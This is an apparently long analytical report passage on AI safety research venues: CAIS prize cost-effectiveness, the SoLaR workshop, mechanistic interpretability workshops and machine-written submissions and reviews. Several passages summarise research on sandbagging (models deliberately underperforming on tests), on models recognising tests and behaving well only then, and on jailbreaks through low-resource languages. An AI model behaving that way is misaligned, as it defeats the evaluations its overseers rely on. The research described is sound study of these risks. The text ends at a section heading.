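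CAIS later commissioned an assessment of its own programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers the workshop, a NeurIPS social event and the Trojan detection contest. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years, meaning years of research weighted by the work's quality and relevance, and tentatively concludes that programmes like these compare well with its baselines. The modellers also considered a hypothetical workshop that was identical except for $75,000 less in awards and would cost $35,000. The real one therefore cost about $110,000, nearly all of it prize money. They estimate that the cheaper version would produce 250 quality-adjusted research years, or about 7,000 per million dollars.

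To be equally cost-effective, the other $75,000 would have to add about 525 research years. That is twice what the modellers expect from the entire cheaper workshop, including its invited talks, reviews, roughly 100 papers and remaining $25,000 in prizes. It is hard to believe that larger prizes could add that much.

The modellers considered another hypothetical programme, a contest like the one on Trojans but with $15,000 less in prizes and a more relevant topic, getting AI agents to avoid seeking power. They estimate its benefit at 490 research years for $50,000, or about 9,900 per million dollars. By their reckoning, paying people to research the right problem is better value than the cheaper workshop.

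These figures are all uncertain because they rest on guesses about how much a prize or a workshop changes what researchers do later. CAIS does not fully endorse them, and Hendrycks, whose workshop was being assessed, gave the modellers some guidance. One reader doubted the assumed difference in effect between the Trojan contest and the other programmes, and could not follow the calculations. The model also cuts all the awards together, without separating those for best papers from those for discussions of existential risk. Still, the modellers had good reason to favour the prizes, since they worked for the lead organiser's nonprofit, and they thought a workshop with a quarter of the prize money was worth modelling.

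Asking for the analysis was a good idea, and the guide that Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote would have helped authors even with no money attached. The $50,000 is harder to defend. A few thousand dollars would have been enough to show that the organisers were serious, and the rest could have paid someone like Carey or Kosoy to work for another year on a problem they had already shown they understood.

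## SoLaR: a workshop joining AI safety and AI ethics research, 2023 to 2025

In 2022 fairness researchers had their own NeurIPS workshop on the same day as ML Safety. The following year Usman Anwar, David Krueger (who had co-written one of the five long-term papers at Safe ML) and ten co-organisers tried to bring the two groups together with a workshop called Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR). It covered language models and systems built on them, which by then interested almost everyone in both groups. SoLaR ran at NeurIPS in December 2023 and December 2024, then in October 2025 at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), a newer and much smaller conference.

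The AI ethics community, which studies present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, is often called FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a continuing struggle between this community and AI safety over public attention and funding. It compares 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers on preventing risks from more capable systems. The two groups shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

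Safety researchers needed a workshop more than ethics researchers did, because they had fewer places to publish. An ethics researcher could get an archival publication at FAccT. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected ethics papers from FAccT and AIES, two conferences with proceedings that have both run since 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so for safety papers they started from an existing collection and added papers from labs, individual researchers and the ML Safety workshop.

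The description in NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023) lists fairness, equity, accountability, transparency and safety as shared commitments, and invites papers from philosophy, law and policy. In NeurIPS's *SoLaR* (2024), the organisers state more explicitly that they want to bring the safety community together with the FATE community, and technical researchers together with policy researchers.

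### Two tracks and five pages

For the 2024 workshop, the organisers divided submissions into two tracks, each with its own pool of reviewers. The technical track was for experiments, algorithms and mathematical theory, and the sociotechnical track was for qualitative studies, policy proposals and conceptual work. SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that a paper suited to FAccT or AIES also suits the sociotechnical track.

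Papers could be up to five pages, excluding references and appendices. Review was double-blind, with at least two reviewers per paper, and authors received the reviews. The organisers welcomed position papers and unfinished work, and encouraged authors to add a statement on the social impact of their research. Their call listed the subjects they welcomed but no scoring criteria, so authors could not tell how reviewers would weigh a new idea against a thorough experiment. Decisions came 25 days after the deadline.

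SoLaR allowed parallel submission to NeurIPS or ICLR. It barred scientific papers that had already appeared at an archival venue, but allowed non-scientific work published outside the main machine-learning venues. A legal scholar could therefore present a published article to engineers, which is sensible if the aim is to get disciplines talking. SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) keeps nearly all of these rules for COLM.

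Having separate reviewers for each track keeps a law paper from being judged by someone who expects a results table. It also means that policy researchers never have to convince engineers, or engineers policy researchers, to get a paper accepted. The tracks did not separate safety from ethics, so a benchmark for gender bias and an experiment on deceptive models, both technical papers, would have gone to the same pool of reviewers.

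The workshop also accepted papers by its own organisers. Alan Chan was an author on three of the 2023 papers, including a highlighted one written with Krueger and two others. Four of the 2024 organisers (Yejin Choi, Maarten Sap, Liwei Jiang and Valentina Pyatkin) were co-authors on one paper about moderating harmful content. There is no sign that they reviewed their own work, but the rule NeurIPS adopted for 2026 would have excluded all four papers.

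### What got in

SoLaR's organisers do not seem to have published the number of submissions for any of the three years, so its acceptance rate is unknown. Their lists of accepted papers are complete enough to count. The subject counts below are based on titles for all three years, and also on abstracts for 2023 and 2025. They include only papers mainly about the subject named, and another reader might classify a few papers differently.

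| | NeurIPS 2023 | NeurIPS 2024 | COLM 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted papers | not published | not published | not published |
| Accepted papers | 60 | 71 | 25 |
| Of these, spotlights (highlighted papers) | 16 | 6 | none marked |
| Mainly about social bias or fairness between groups | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Mainly about deception, hidden abilities or a model's awareness of itself | 2 | 8 | 0 |
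| With a recognisable independent safety author | at least 6 | at least 12 | at least 2 |

The workshop accepted papers from both the AI safety and AI ethics communities every year, if "safety" includes attacks on models and defences against them. The other papers each year covered privacy, interpretability, hallucination, regulation and low-resource languages, and many could have come from either community.

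Long-term safety, by contrast, was well represented in 2024, with three papers on sandbagging alone (a model deliberately doing worse on a test than it could), but absent in 2025. *Accepted Papers*, SoLaR's 2025 list for COLM, has about eight papers on attacks, defences and unlearning (making a model forget something), and none on whether a model might pursue goals of its own. With only 25 papers, this could be chance.

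The last row of the table is the roughest estimate. The lists give authors' names without affiliations, so the count relies on general knowledge of who the authors were rather than the affiliations printed on each paper. It includes a paper if at least one author was then working at a safety or AI governance nonprofit, in a fellowship, or independently.

That gives six papers for 2023. Three had authors from nonprofits, one each from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and SaferAI. One came from a fellowship, and two were by researchers working outside any university or company. For 2024 it gives twelve. Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter wrote the three sandbagging papers with others, while working independently or through fellowships. Two papers had authors from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, two had authors from GovAI, and one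 had authors from the Center for AI Safety. The other four came through fellowships, three from MATS and one from LASR Labs. At COLM, Kellin Pelrine of the nonprofit FAR.AI co-wrote two papers, and two more seem to have come from SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme.

At least a tenth of SoLaR papers in 2023 and a sixth in 2024 involved independent researchers. The true shares are probably higher, because few people would recognise the name of an unaffiliated newcomer. Even these minimum shares are a clear change from Safe ML, where Kosoy was the only independent author of a long-term paper.

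### Two papers and what became of them

Two of the 2023 papers had very different outcomes, though they are only examples and are not evidence of how often SoLaR papers went on to a main conference.

Rudolf Laine and Alexander Meinke, who were then doing safety research outside universities and AI companies, wrote *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* with Owain Evans. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test, which would make the test worthless. The researchers wrote one set of questions to test whether a model could judge what it can and cannot influence in the world, and another to test whether it could recognise which stage a piece of text came from, such as training, testing or deployment. Only the most capable models did better than chance.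 Telling a model that it was a language model raised its score on the influence questions by 9 to 21 percentage points, but had mixed effects on the other set.

SoLaR gave a spotlight to an early report on the project that became *Me, Myself, and AI*. The project took another half a year or more to finish and grew to nine authors, seven task categories and about 13,000 questions. The final paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024 in the fully reviewed track for datasets and benchmarks.

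*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, by Hugo Fry, Seamus Fallows and colleagues, came from AI Safety Hub Labs, the fellowship that later became LASR Labs. Contrast-consistent search is a method for finding out what a model internally treats as true, without giving it any correct answers. It takes a question and feeds the model two versions, one answered "yes" and the other "no". A small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's activations and assigns each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts the probe to minimise

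[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything. The right-hand term prevents that, because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is near zero.

Fry and colleagues replaced this formula with one that has an adjustable setting. One value of the setting produced almost the same probe as the original formula, and another produced a probe that scored higher on test questions, though they call that result tentative. The paper does not seem to have appeared at a main conference. Its result is small and concerns one component of one method, so a full-length version would probably have added little. The newcomers who wrote it probably just wanted a reviewed paper and a poster at NeurIPS.

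### Did the joint format work?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue but do not address each other's arguments, from "critical bridging", in which they work on shared problems and argue about their differences directly. SoLaR, which they do not discuss, had elements of both.

The invited talks mostly presented the two fields side by side without connecting them. In 2023 Deborah Raji spoke on evaluating real-world harms, Diyi Yang on culture, Anton Korinek on economic disruption, Andy Zou on universal jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training) and Evans on whether models can reason without writing their reasoning down. The speakers were strong and the time was divided fairly, but each could give their usual talk without engaging with the other field. In 2024 the subjects ranged from robustness to law and randomised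 trials inside the British government.

The 2024 panel was a better attempt at bridging the two fields. Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell and Jeff Clune, with Jakob Foerster as moderator, discussed whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more capable, general-purpose models at all. Bengio had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, while Mitchell is best known for her work on AI ethics. Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about discrimination may both answer no, but for reasons that lead to quite different policies. An hour's discussion can bring out that difference in a way that consecutive talks cannot.

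In 2023 the organisers gave the best paper award to Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, who found that GPT-4's safety training mostly failed in languages with little training data. Poor coverage of these languages had been a fairness problem because it mainly hurt the people who speak them, but the paper showed that it was also a security problem for everyone else.

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found a similar overlap in how companies train models on people's preferences. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The researchers proved that when annotators differ in ways the data do not record, standard training in effect ranks answers by Borda count, which is based on how often each answer beats the alternatives. This ranking does not reflect how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another.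 Suppose two-thirds of annotators slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and A badly harms the remaining third. A ranks higher, although B might be better on average. Whose preferences count is a classic question in AI ethics. The researchers' remedy, which estimates a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one, also made models less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Nicholas Carlini, one of the ML Safety organisers and by then at Anthropic, generalised from this sort of overlap at COLM in 2025, the day before SoLaR met. He argued that progress on any one risk from language models helps with the others. SoLaR's papers only partly support this claim. Swanand Kadhe and colleagues reported in 2023 that a popular way of making models forget unwanted data can also make them less fair, and they had to add an extra step to correct this.

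The Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR) at Brown University raised a different objection to Carlini's talk. CNTR's *Imagining Dystopias* (2025) welcomes the sentiment but argues that the two sides are not equally funded, since billionaires pay for research on existential risk while government cuts fall on the institutions that study present harms. In CNTR's *We Can't Lose Focus!* (2025), another researcher describes a COLM talk whose speaker asked who in the room thought AI would not replace all the important economic aspects of society. Only the researcher raised a hand, and the speaker replied that the talk was probably not for them. A workshop can give both sides equal speaking time, but it can do little about either complaint.

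There is also no sign that SoLaR changed who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language conferences between 2020 and 2025, and finds that more than 80% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. That share depends partly on the relative sizes of the two groups. Random pairing would give 50% if they were equal, but 82% if one had nine-tenths of the researchers. The study also finds that people in different groups are further apart in the co-author network, which is harder to explain by size. It did not test the effect of workshops, and two days at NeurIPS would be unlikely to show up in data on this scale.

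### From NeurIPS to COLM

SoLaR's third edition took place on 10 October 2025 in Montreal, on the last day of COLM. The previous edition was at NeurIPS (SoLaR, 2025), and the organisers give no reason for the change. They may have applied to NeurIPS and been rejected, or preferred a conference where everyone works on language models.

Two successful years did not guarantee the workshop a permanent place, and past success can even lead organisers to write a weak proposal. NeurIPS (2023) listed relying too heavily on a series' past success among the common faults in that year's applications.

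In November 2025, NeurIPS hosted another workshop on much the same theme, ResponsibleFM (2025). Its invited speakers included Bengio and Yang, who had both appeared at SoLaR. Reviewers had four days between the paper deadline on 3 November and the decisions promised for 7 November.

SoLaR moved from NeurIPS to COLM in 2025. COLM drew just over a thousand people, a small fraction of the attendance at NeurIPS, and SoLaR accepted about a third as many papers as the year before. The submission deadline also moved from mid-September to late June. Someone who spent the summer of 2024 in a fellowship could finish a paper in August and send it to SoLaR a few weeks later, but a fellow who started in June 2025 would have had to submit almost immediately.

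## The mechanistic interpretability workshops, 2024 to 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input) to work out what algorithm the network has learned. Safety researchers hope to use it to check directly what a model is doing, because a model can behave well in tests for the wrong reasons.

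SoLaR shrank to 25 papers in 2025, while submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop grew from 143 at ICML 2024 to 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), the workshop's 2026 programme chairs, report these submission counts in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*.

Mechanistic interpretability suits independent researchers unusually well. Much of the work needs only a small open model and modest computing power, and the organisers of the first workshop credited much of the field's growth to free tutorials and software. People outside universities and companies also helped to set the agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out the field's unsolved problems. Sharkey and Chughtai were at Apollo Research, and their co-authors included people at FAR.AI,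 EleutherAI, METR and the MATS fellowship as well as at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT.

### Vienna, July 2024

The series began in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Its seven organisers thought that researchers in industry and academia were working on the same problems in separate groups, each with its own notation. On the website of the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024), they invited four-page and eight-page papers and said reviewers would judge them on originality, technical strength and relevance. They accepted 93 of the 143 submissions (65%) and took 25 days to decide.

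Besides ordinary research papers, the workshop organisers asked for rigorous negative results, open-source software, models, datasets, coding tutorials, clear explanations of badly explained ideas, and position pieces. Much of this work is hard to publish at a main conference, and people without a university post do a good deal of it. One example the organisers gave was ARENA, a set of coding tutorials that many newcomers use to learn the subject.

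Negative results were worth asking for because the field has a credibility problem, which the organisers acknowledged. Critics accuse it of studying cherry-picked toy tasks. One open question on the website was whether mechanistic methods can beat simpler ones, such as fine-tuning, in a "fair fight". Researchers can't answer that question if they publish only the comparisons in which mechanistic methods do better.

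The organisers refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. They allowed papers that were under review elsewhere or had appeared at other workshops.

The day included two one-hour poster sessions, an hour of longer talks by authors, two half-hour sessions of short talks, three invited talks and a panel. Two of the four panellists, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Atticus Geiger of the small research group Pr(Ai)²R, worked outside universities and large companies. The cash prizes totalled $1,750, less than a fiftieth of what ML Safety had offered in 2022.

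### What became of the five prize papers

The organisers gave three cash prizes and two honourable mentions. Four of the five papers later appeared at a main conference.

The $1,000 first prize went to a team at the University of Chicago for work on how language models represent categories. A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and has a vector γ(y) for every possible next word y. The probability of y grows with the match between the two:

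P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / sum of the same expression over all words

Earlier research had treated a contrast such as male and female as a direction in a model's representation space. But many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) defined vectors for these too. They derived that the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal" should be at right angles to the vector for "animal", and that the members of a simple category should form the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four). They tested this on Google's open model Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They presented the work in a talk at ICLR 2025, where only the top 1.8% of submissions were given talks.

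The paper's main claim has fared less well than its publication record. *The geometry of feelings and nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports experiments that found the same right angles practically everywhere, including where they should not appear. A fuller post, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, adds mathematical arguments and extends the objection to the more complex shapes. The objection is serious because vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly at right angles anyway, so a right angle between "animal" and "bird" means little until someone has tried the same measurement on nonsense.

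*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes a position between the prize-winning paper and its critics on the forums. Its experiments show that the hierarchical structure is real and robust, but that it need not come from exactly perpendicular directions. The structure also appears in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from which words occur near each other. Two sets of reviewers honoured the prize-winning paper, and forum posts supplied the control experiment it lacked. The LessWrong post on feelings and nonsense introduces that paper as the workshop's prize winner, so the prize may have brought it some critical readers.

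The second prize, $500, went to Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) for *InversionView*, a method for reading what an activation contains. They start from the idea that an activation encodes whatever is common to all the inputs that produce nearly the same activation. If those inputs all contain the same number of a certain letter and have nothing else in common, the activation presumably encodes the count. To find such inputs, they train a second model that takes an activation and generates texts likely to have produced it. They tried this on counting characters, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, adding three-digit numbers and recalling facts. The paper appeared at the main conference of NeurIPS 2024. Saarland University, where coauthor Michael Hahn works, had already announced the prize in a news item, *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*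 (2024).

The third prize went to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024), which proposes statistical tests for the common claim that a small circuit inside a model is responsible for some behaviour. A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour by itself, the behaviour should depend on that circuit and not on the rest of the network, and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts. The team tested six circuits from the literature. Those that researchers had built into a model passed, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. Seven of the eight authors were at Columbia or the University of Michigan, and the eighth, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, was at FAR.AI. This paper, too, went to NeurIPS 2024.

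Aaron Mueller's honourable mention is the only one of the five without a later venue. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) criticises the field's standard experiment, which is to change one component and see whether the output changes. If two components can each produce the answer alone, disabling either one has no effect, so the experimenter concludes that neither matters. In a network, A can also affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C, which makes it risky to draw a circuit by joining up pairwise effects. The paper is useful to anyone who runs these experiments, but it has a single author and consists mainly of argument, which workshops accept more readily than main conferences do.

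The other honourable mention is the best example of independent work among the five. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's activations into parts that mean something to people. An autoencoder rewrites each activation vector x as a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

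where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, each f measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the f's to zero, so only a few features describe any one input. The trouble is that nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, and so nobody can tell whether an autoencoder has found them.

Karvonen and colleagues got round this by using small models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. Anyone can look up the facts about a chess position, such as whether there is a knight on f3, and there are 768 facts of this kind (12 types of piece on 64 squares). For each fact the researchers found the feature that detected it best, and gave that feature an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Their measure of an autoencoder's quality, coverage, is the average of these best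 scores:

coverage = average, over all facts, of the highest F1 that any feature achieves

They also measured how well one could rebuild the board from features that are right at least 95% of the time when active.

The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and used the two measures to assess a new training method. The usual penalty adds up the feature activations, f, so it shrinks the large ones as well as removing the small ones. The new method adds up fᵖ and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active features. It performed about as well as a rival method that needs more computation. The researchers concede that the measures depend on which facts they thought to list.

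Karvonen and colleagues presented their paper as a poster at the NeurIPS 2024 main conference. Three of the nine authors gave their affiliation as "Independent". MATS lists three of the authors as fellows: Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and Benjamin Wright.

Three of the five papers went to NeurIPS, which had closed its 2024 submissions a week before the workshop's deadline of 29 May, so they were probably complete and under review already. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists the first-prize paper twice under ICML 2024 workshops, before its ICLR entry. The five papers therefore don't show that the workshop turned drafts into conference papers. The workshop did give authors a faster verdict, on 23 June, about three months before NeurIPS announced its own. The organisers also picked well by the standards of main-conference reviewers, though five papers out of 93 are little evidence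 of the quality of the other 88.

### From 143 submissions to 801

The second workshop took place in San Diego on 7 December 2025, and the third in Seoul in July 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, put attendance in San Diego at over 600. That is about six times the attendance at Safe ML in 2019.

| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
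| Submitted papers | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| Accepted papers | 93 | no figure given | about 200 in person; perhaps 350 in all |
| Paper acceptance rate | 65% | unknown | about 25% in person; 44% in all |
| Attendance | no figure given | over 600 | no figure given |
| Share of papers with one author | about 9% | no figure given | 24% |
| Work from other venues | allowed if under review, refused if accepted | allowed if under review at NeurIPS | allowed if under review at NeurIPS or accepted at ICML |

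The organisers' written accounts of the 2025 workshop do not seem to include a count of accepted papers, so its rate is unknown.

Only seven months separated the second and third workshops. Arditi and colleagues attribute the growth partly to the general expansion of AI research and partly to AI tools that make papers easier to produce. They do not try to separate the two, but their figures for single-author papers offer a clue. These papers rose from about 13 in 2024 to about 190 in 2026, which accounts for more than a quarter of the whole increase. The share of submissions whose first author had at least one other first-author paper at the same workshop rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six papers.

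A single-author paper often comes from someone working without a research group, but now it can also come from someone who spent a weekend working with a coding agent.

### Was the 2026 acceptance rate 25% or 44%?

After the decisions went out in June 2026, people involved with the workshop reported online that it had received around 800 submissions and accepted just under 200. That would make it slightly more selective than the ICML main conference, which accepted 26.6%. But another online post quoted an acceptance rate of 44% from a notification email.

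Both figures are probably correct. ICML had allotted the workshop about 200 poster places. According to Arditi and colleagues, area chairs judged that more papers than that met the workshop's standard, so the organisers accepted the rest as virtual posters, a category they had not used before. About 200 papers out of 801 is 25%, and 44% of 801 is about 350, which would leave about 150 virtual posters. The number would be somewhat lower if the email's 44% excluded the 59 papers that the chairs had rejected before review.

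The 44% figure is the better guide to how good a paper had to be. The 25% figure is the chance of presenting a poster in person in Seoul, which depended as much on ICML's floor space as on the reviewers. A virtual poster saves an unfunded author the airfare, but the author misses the in-person poster session.

Neither figure shows that the workshop had become harder to get into than the main conference, because the two had different pools of submissions. Nearly everything submitted to a main conference is meant to be a finished paper, while the workshop also invited unpublished work at any stage.

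The pools also overlap. The workshop's deadline was 8 May, and NeurIPS had closed its full-paper submissions on 6 May, so authors could send the same work to both in one week. ICML had sent out its own decisions by 30 April, when Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) announced that the conference had accepted an interpretability paper by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak as a spotlight, among the top 2.2% of submissions. Under the 2026 rules, Xue and Andrzejak could have sent that paper to the workshop as well, and so could anyone whose paper ICML had just rejected. A first-time author was therefore competing for those 200 places against papers that had already been through ICML's harder review, including some it had accepted.

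An acceptance rate falls when more weak papers arrive, even if the standard stays the same. If a workshop accepts 350 of 600 papers, its rate is 58%. If it then receives another 200 weak papers and rejects them all, the rate drops to 44%, although the decisions on the original 600 are the same. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026.

### Machine-written papers, machine-written reviews

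Arditi and colleagues read some abstracts three times without understanding what they claimed, although all three are specialists. Before review began, they screened every submission for abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated and for references to nonexistent papers. One of them then checked each flagged paper by hand. They rejected 59 papers at this stage, all with incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously fabricated citations.

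They later ran all the papers and reviews through Pangram, which estimates whether a passage reads as AI-written. Pangram detects style, so it cannot show whether a person did the research and had a model write it up. Still, its results correlated with the workshop's decisions. More than 90% of the spotlight papers had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged, and the flagged share rose steadily through the lower tiers of acceptance and was highest among rejected papers. It was also above average for single-author papers and papers from people with several first-author submissions.

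Reviewers were also using AI to write their reviews. In 2024 almost every review read as human-written. By 2026 half had at least one passage flagged as AI-generated, and 17% were flagged in full. Heavily AI-generated papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-generated reviews and 3.08 from human ones. The chairs could compare both kinds of review on 24 of these papers, and the AI-generated recommendation was 1.38 points higher on average.

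This comparison rules out that the AI-generated reviews just happened to go to better papers. However, people who delegate their reviewing may be lenient anyway, and 24 papers is a small sample. Either way, a bad paper's chances depended partly on whether its reviewers read it.

The workshop almost certainly had to rely on inexperienced reviewers. NeurIPS's planning rule is one reviewer per submission, so the 742 papers that went to review needed about as many reviewers, which may well be more people than attended the workshop in San Diego. In August 2025 the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) were already asking anyone who had written a paper in the field to review.

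Arditi and colleagues propose publishing the authors' names on every submission after review, including rejected papers, as ICLR does. People might then hesitate to put their names on text they have not read. One reader of the analysis doubted that this would work, because most of the new authors have no reputation in the field to lose. The proposal would also hurt honest beginners, whose first rejected draft would stay online under their name. Another reader pointed to a remedy at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, the journal that published the *Open Problems* paper. It is giving each author an annual budget, enough for two papers if they write alone or nine if they always have eight co-authors. A workshop could adopt a simpler limit, such as one first-author paper per person, which would hardly affect a fellow with a single project.

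### Letting in papers that had already got in elsewhere

The organisers stayed open to many kinds of work but changed their policy on papers already accepted elsewhere. In July 2025 Neel Nanda wrote for the committee of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) that any submission could qualify if it argued convincingly that it furthered the field. In 2024 the organisers had turned away anything that a peer-reviewed venue had accepted, but in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) they welcomed papers "already accepted to the ICML main conference".

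There is a good case for presenting main-conference papers at the workshop too. A main-conference poster is one among thousands, and most of the people who walk past it work on something else. At the workshop, the same paper reaches specialists, who can see the year's best work in one room. Including these papers also makes the workshop more representative of the field.

The timing was unfortunate, though, because the workshop had 801 submissions and room for only about 200 posters. Each place given to an ICML paper left one fewer for newcomers, and the ICML author already had a poster at the same conference that week. The workshop could have kept most of the benefit of including main-conference papers by giving them short talks or a joint session and reserving the poster places for people without one.

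The rule also depends on the host conference. NeurIPS does not want its workshops to repeat work from the main conference, so the organisers could not do the same there.

### Who runs the workshops

Geiger, of Pr(Ai)²R, was the only member of the 2024 committee who gave an affiliation outside a university or a large company. The other six were at Oxford, Tel Aviv University, Berkeley, MIT and Google DeepMind.

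The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in San Diego lists thirteen organisers on its own website, four of them from nonprofits, fellowships or small independent groups. Geiger was still among the four. Stefan Heimersheim was at FAR.AI, and Lawrence Chan, a Berkeley doctoral student when he was on the 2024 committee, was now at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Matthew Wearden was the London director of MATS, which brings newcomers to Berkeley for twelve weeks to work under a mentor. The official NeurIPS listing has twelve names, because it omits Wearden and the operations lead, Jemima Jones, and adds Sarah Wiegreffe. One of the three keynote speakers, Sarah Schwettmann, had co-founded the nonprofit Transluce.

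The organisers' affiliations understate the workshops' connection to MATS. Nanda works for Google DeepMind but is one of the busiest mentors at MATS, and two of the doctoral students on the 2025 committee, Andy Arditi and Anna Soligo, had been MATS fellows. Arditi became a programme chair in 2026. Someone can evidently go from a fellowship to running the field's main workshop in about two years, which would be very fast in most academic subjects.

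The NeurIPS conflict-of-interest rule for 2026 bars organisers and people with personal ties to them from submitting, which would be awkward for a committee like this. Nanda's current fellows would probably be unable to submit. If NeurIPS treated Wearden's job as a tie to everyone in his programme, the rule might exclude all of MATS. The committee could avoid this by dropping its mentors and fellowship staff, but they know the newcomers and do much of the work. ICML and ICLR have announced no such ban, so a committee of mentors has good reason to apply there instead.

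None of the seven organisers co-wrote any of the five papers, so the rule would not have affected the 2024 prizes, at least on authorship grounds. David Bau, who gave the opening talk, co-wrote the board-game paper, but the rule does not cover speakers.

### A conference, or several smaller workshops?

If submissions double twice more, the workshop will receive about 3,200, roughly as many as ICLR did in 2022. Arditi and colleagues remark that it would then be the size of a small conference. A one-day meeting with volunteer organisers is ill-suited to that size.

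A separate conference on mechanistic interpretability would have several days, proceedings, and as much poster space as the organisers chose to rent. AI ethics already has FAccT and AIES, and language models have COLM. A separate conference would also end the yearly uncertainty about getting a workshop slot. ICML's workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette, decided case by case whether a returning team should keep its topic or make way for a new group.

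But some of the 3,200 submissions that a conference planned for would be papers nobody wants to read, so it would help to find out first how many would remain under a limit on papers per author. Independent researchers also go to ICML partly to meet people who have never heard of MATS, and fewer of those people would travel to a meeting on interpretability alone. If the conference published archival proceedings, authors could no longer send the same paper to both it and NeurIPS. Four of the five prize-winning papers in 2024 ended up at NeurIPS or ICLR, so many authors might keep their best work for those conferences.

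Splitting the subject into narrower workshops would be easier, and has already begun. NeurIPS 2025 hosted CogInterp, on interpreting high-level cognition in models, on the same day as the main workshop. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues ran *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, on image models, at CVPR, the main computer-vision conference. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, NEMI (2026), held its third edition at Boston University in August. It is open to researchers at all levels from the surrounding region, many of whom can attend without a flight or a conference ticket.

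Splitting the workshop would bring more poster space at the big conferences if each new workshop got its own allotment, but getting them all accepted would be difficult. Neu and Paquette had only 44 places for the whole of machine learning, so four interpretability proposals would mostly compete with one another. A sensible split would follow the debate that Lee and Arcuschin Moreno built their 2026 programme around. "Ambitious" researchers want to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible, while "pragmatic" ones want whatever understanding helps with a practical problem now. Their papers need different reviewers, and a reviewer from one side may well see little point in a good paper from the other.

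In December 2026, NeurIPS will have two interpretability workshops in Sydney and one in Atlanta. That should provide space for more posters in total, but the people who filled one room in San Diego will be split between two continents.

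## Fellowship papers: LASR Labs, MATS, Apart Research and AI Safety Camp

At least four of the 2024 SoLaR papers came out of fellowships, and several organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop are former fellows. The programmes that produce such papers have different requirements. LASR Labs in London requires every team to write a paper. MATS pairs fellows with mentors and is more flexible about what they produce. Apart Research starts with weekend hackathons and gives longer support to the best participants. AI Safety Camp brings volunteers together to work on a project for a few months, and most of its projects have ended in blog posts.

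### Thirteen weeks and one paper

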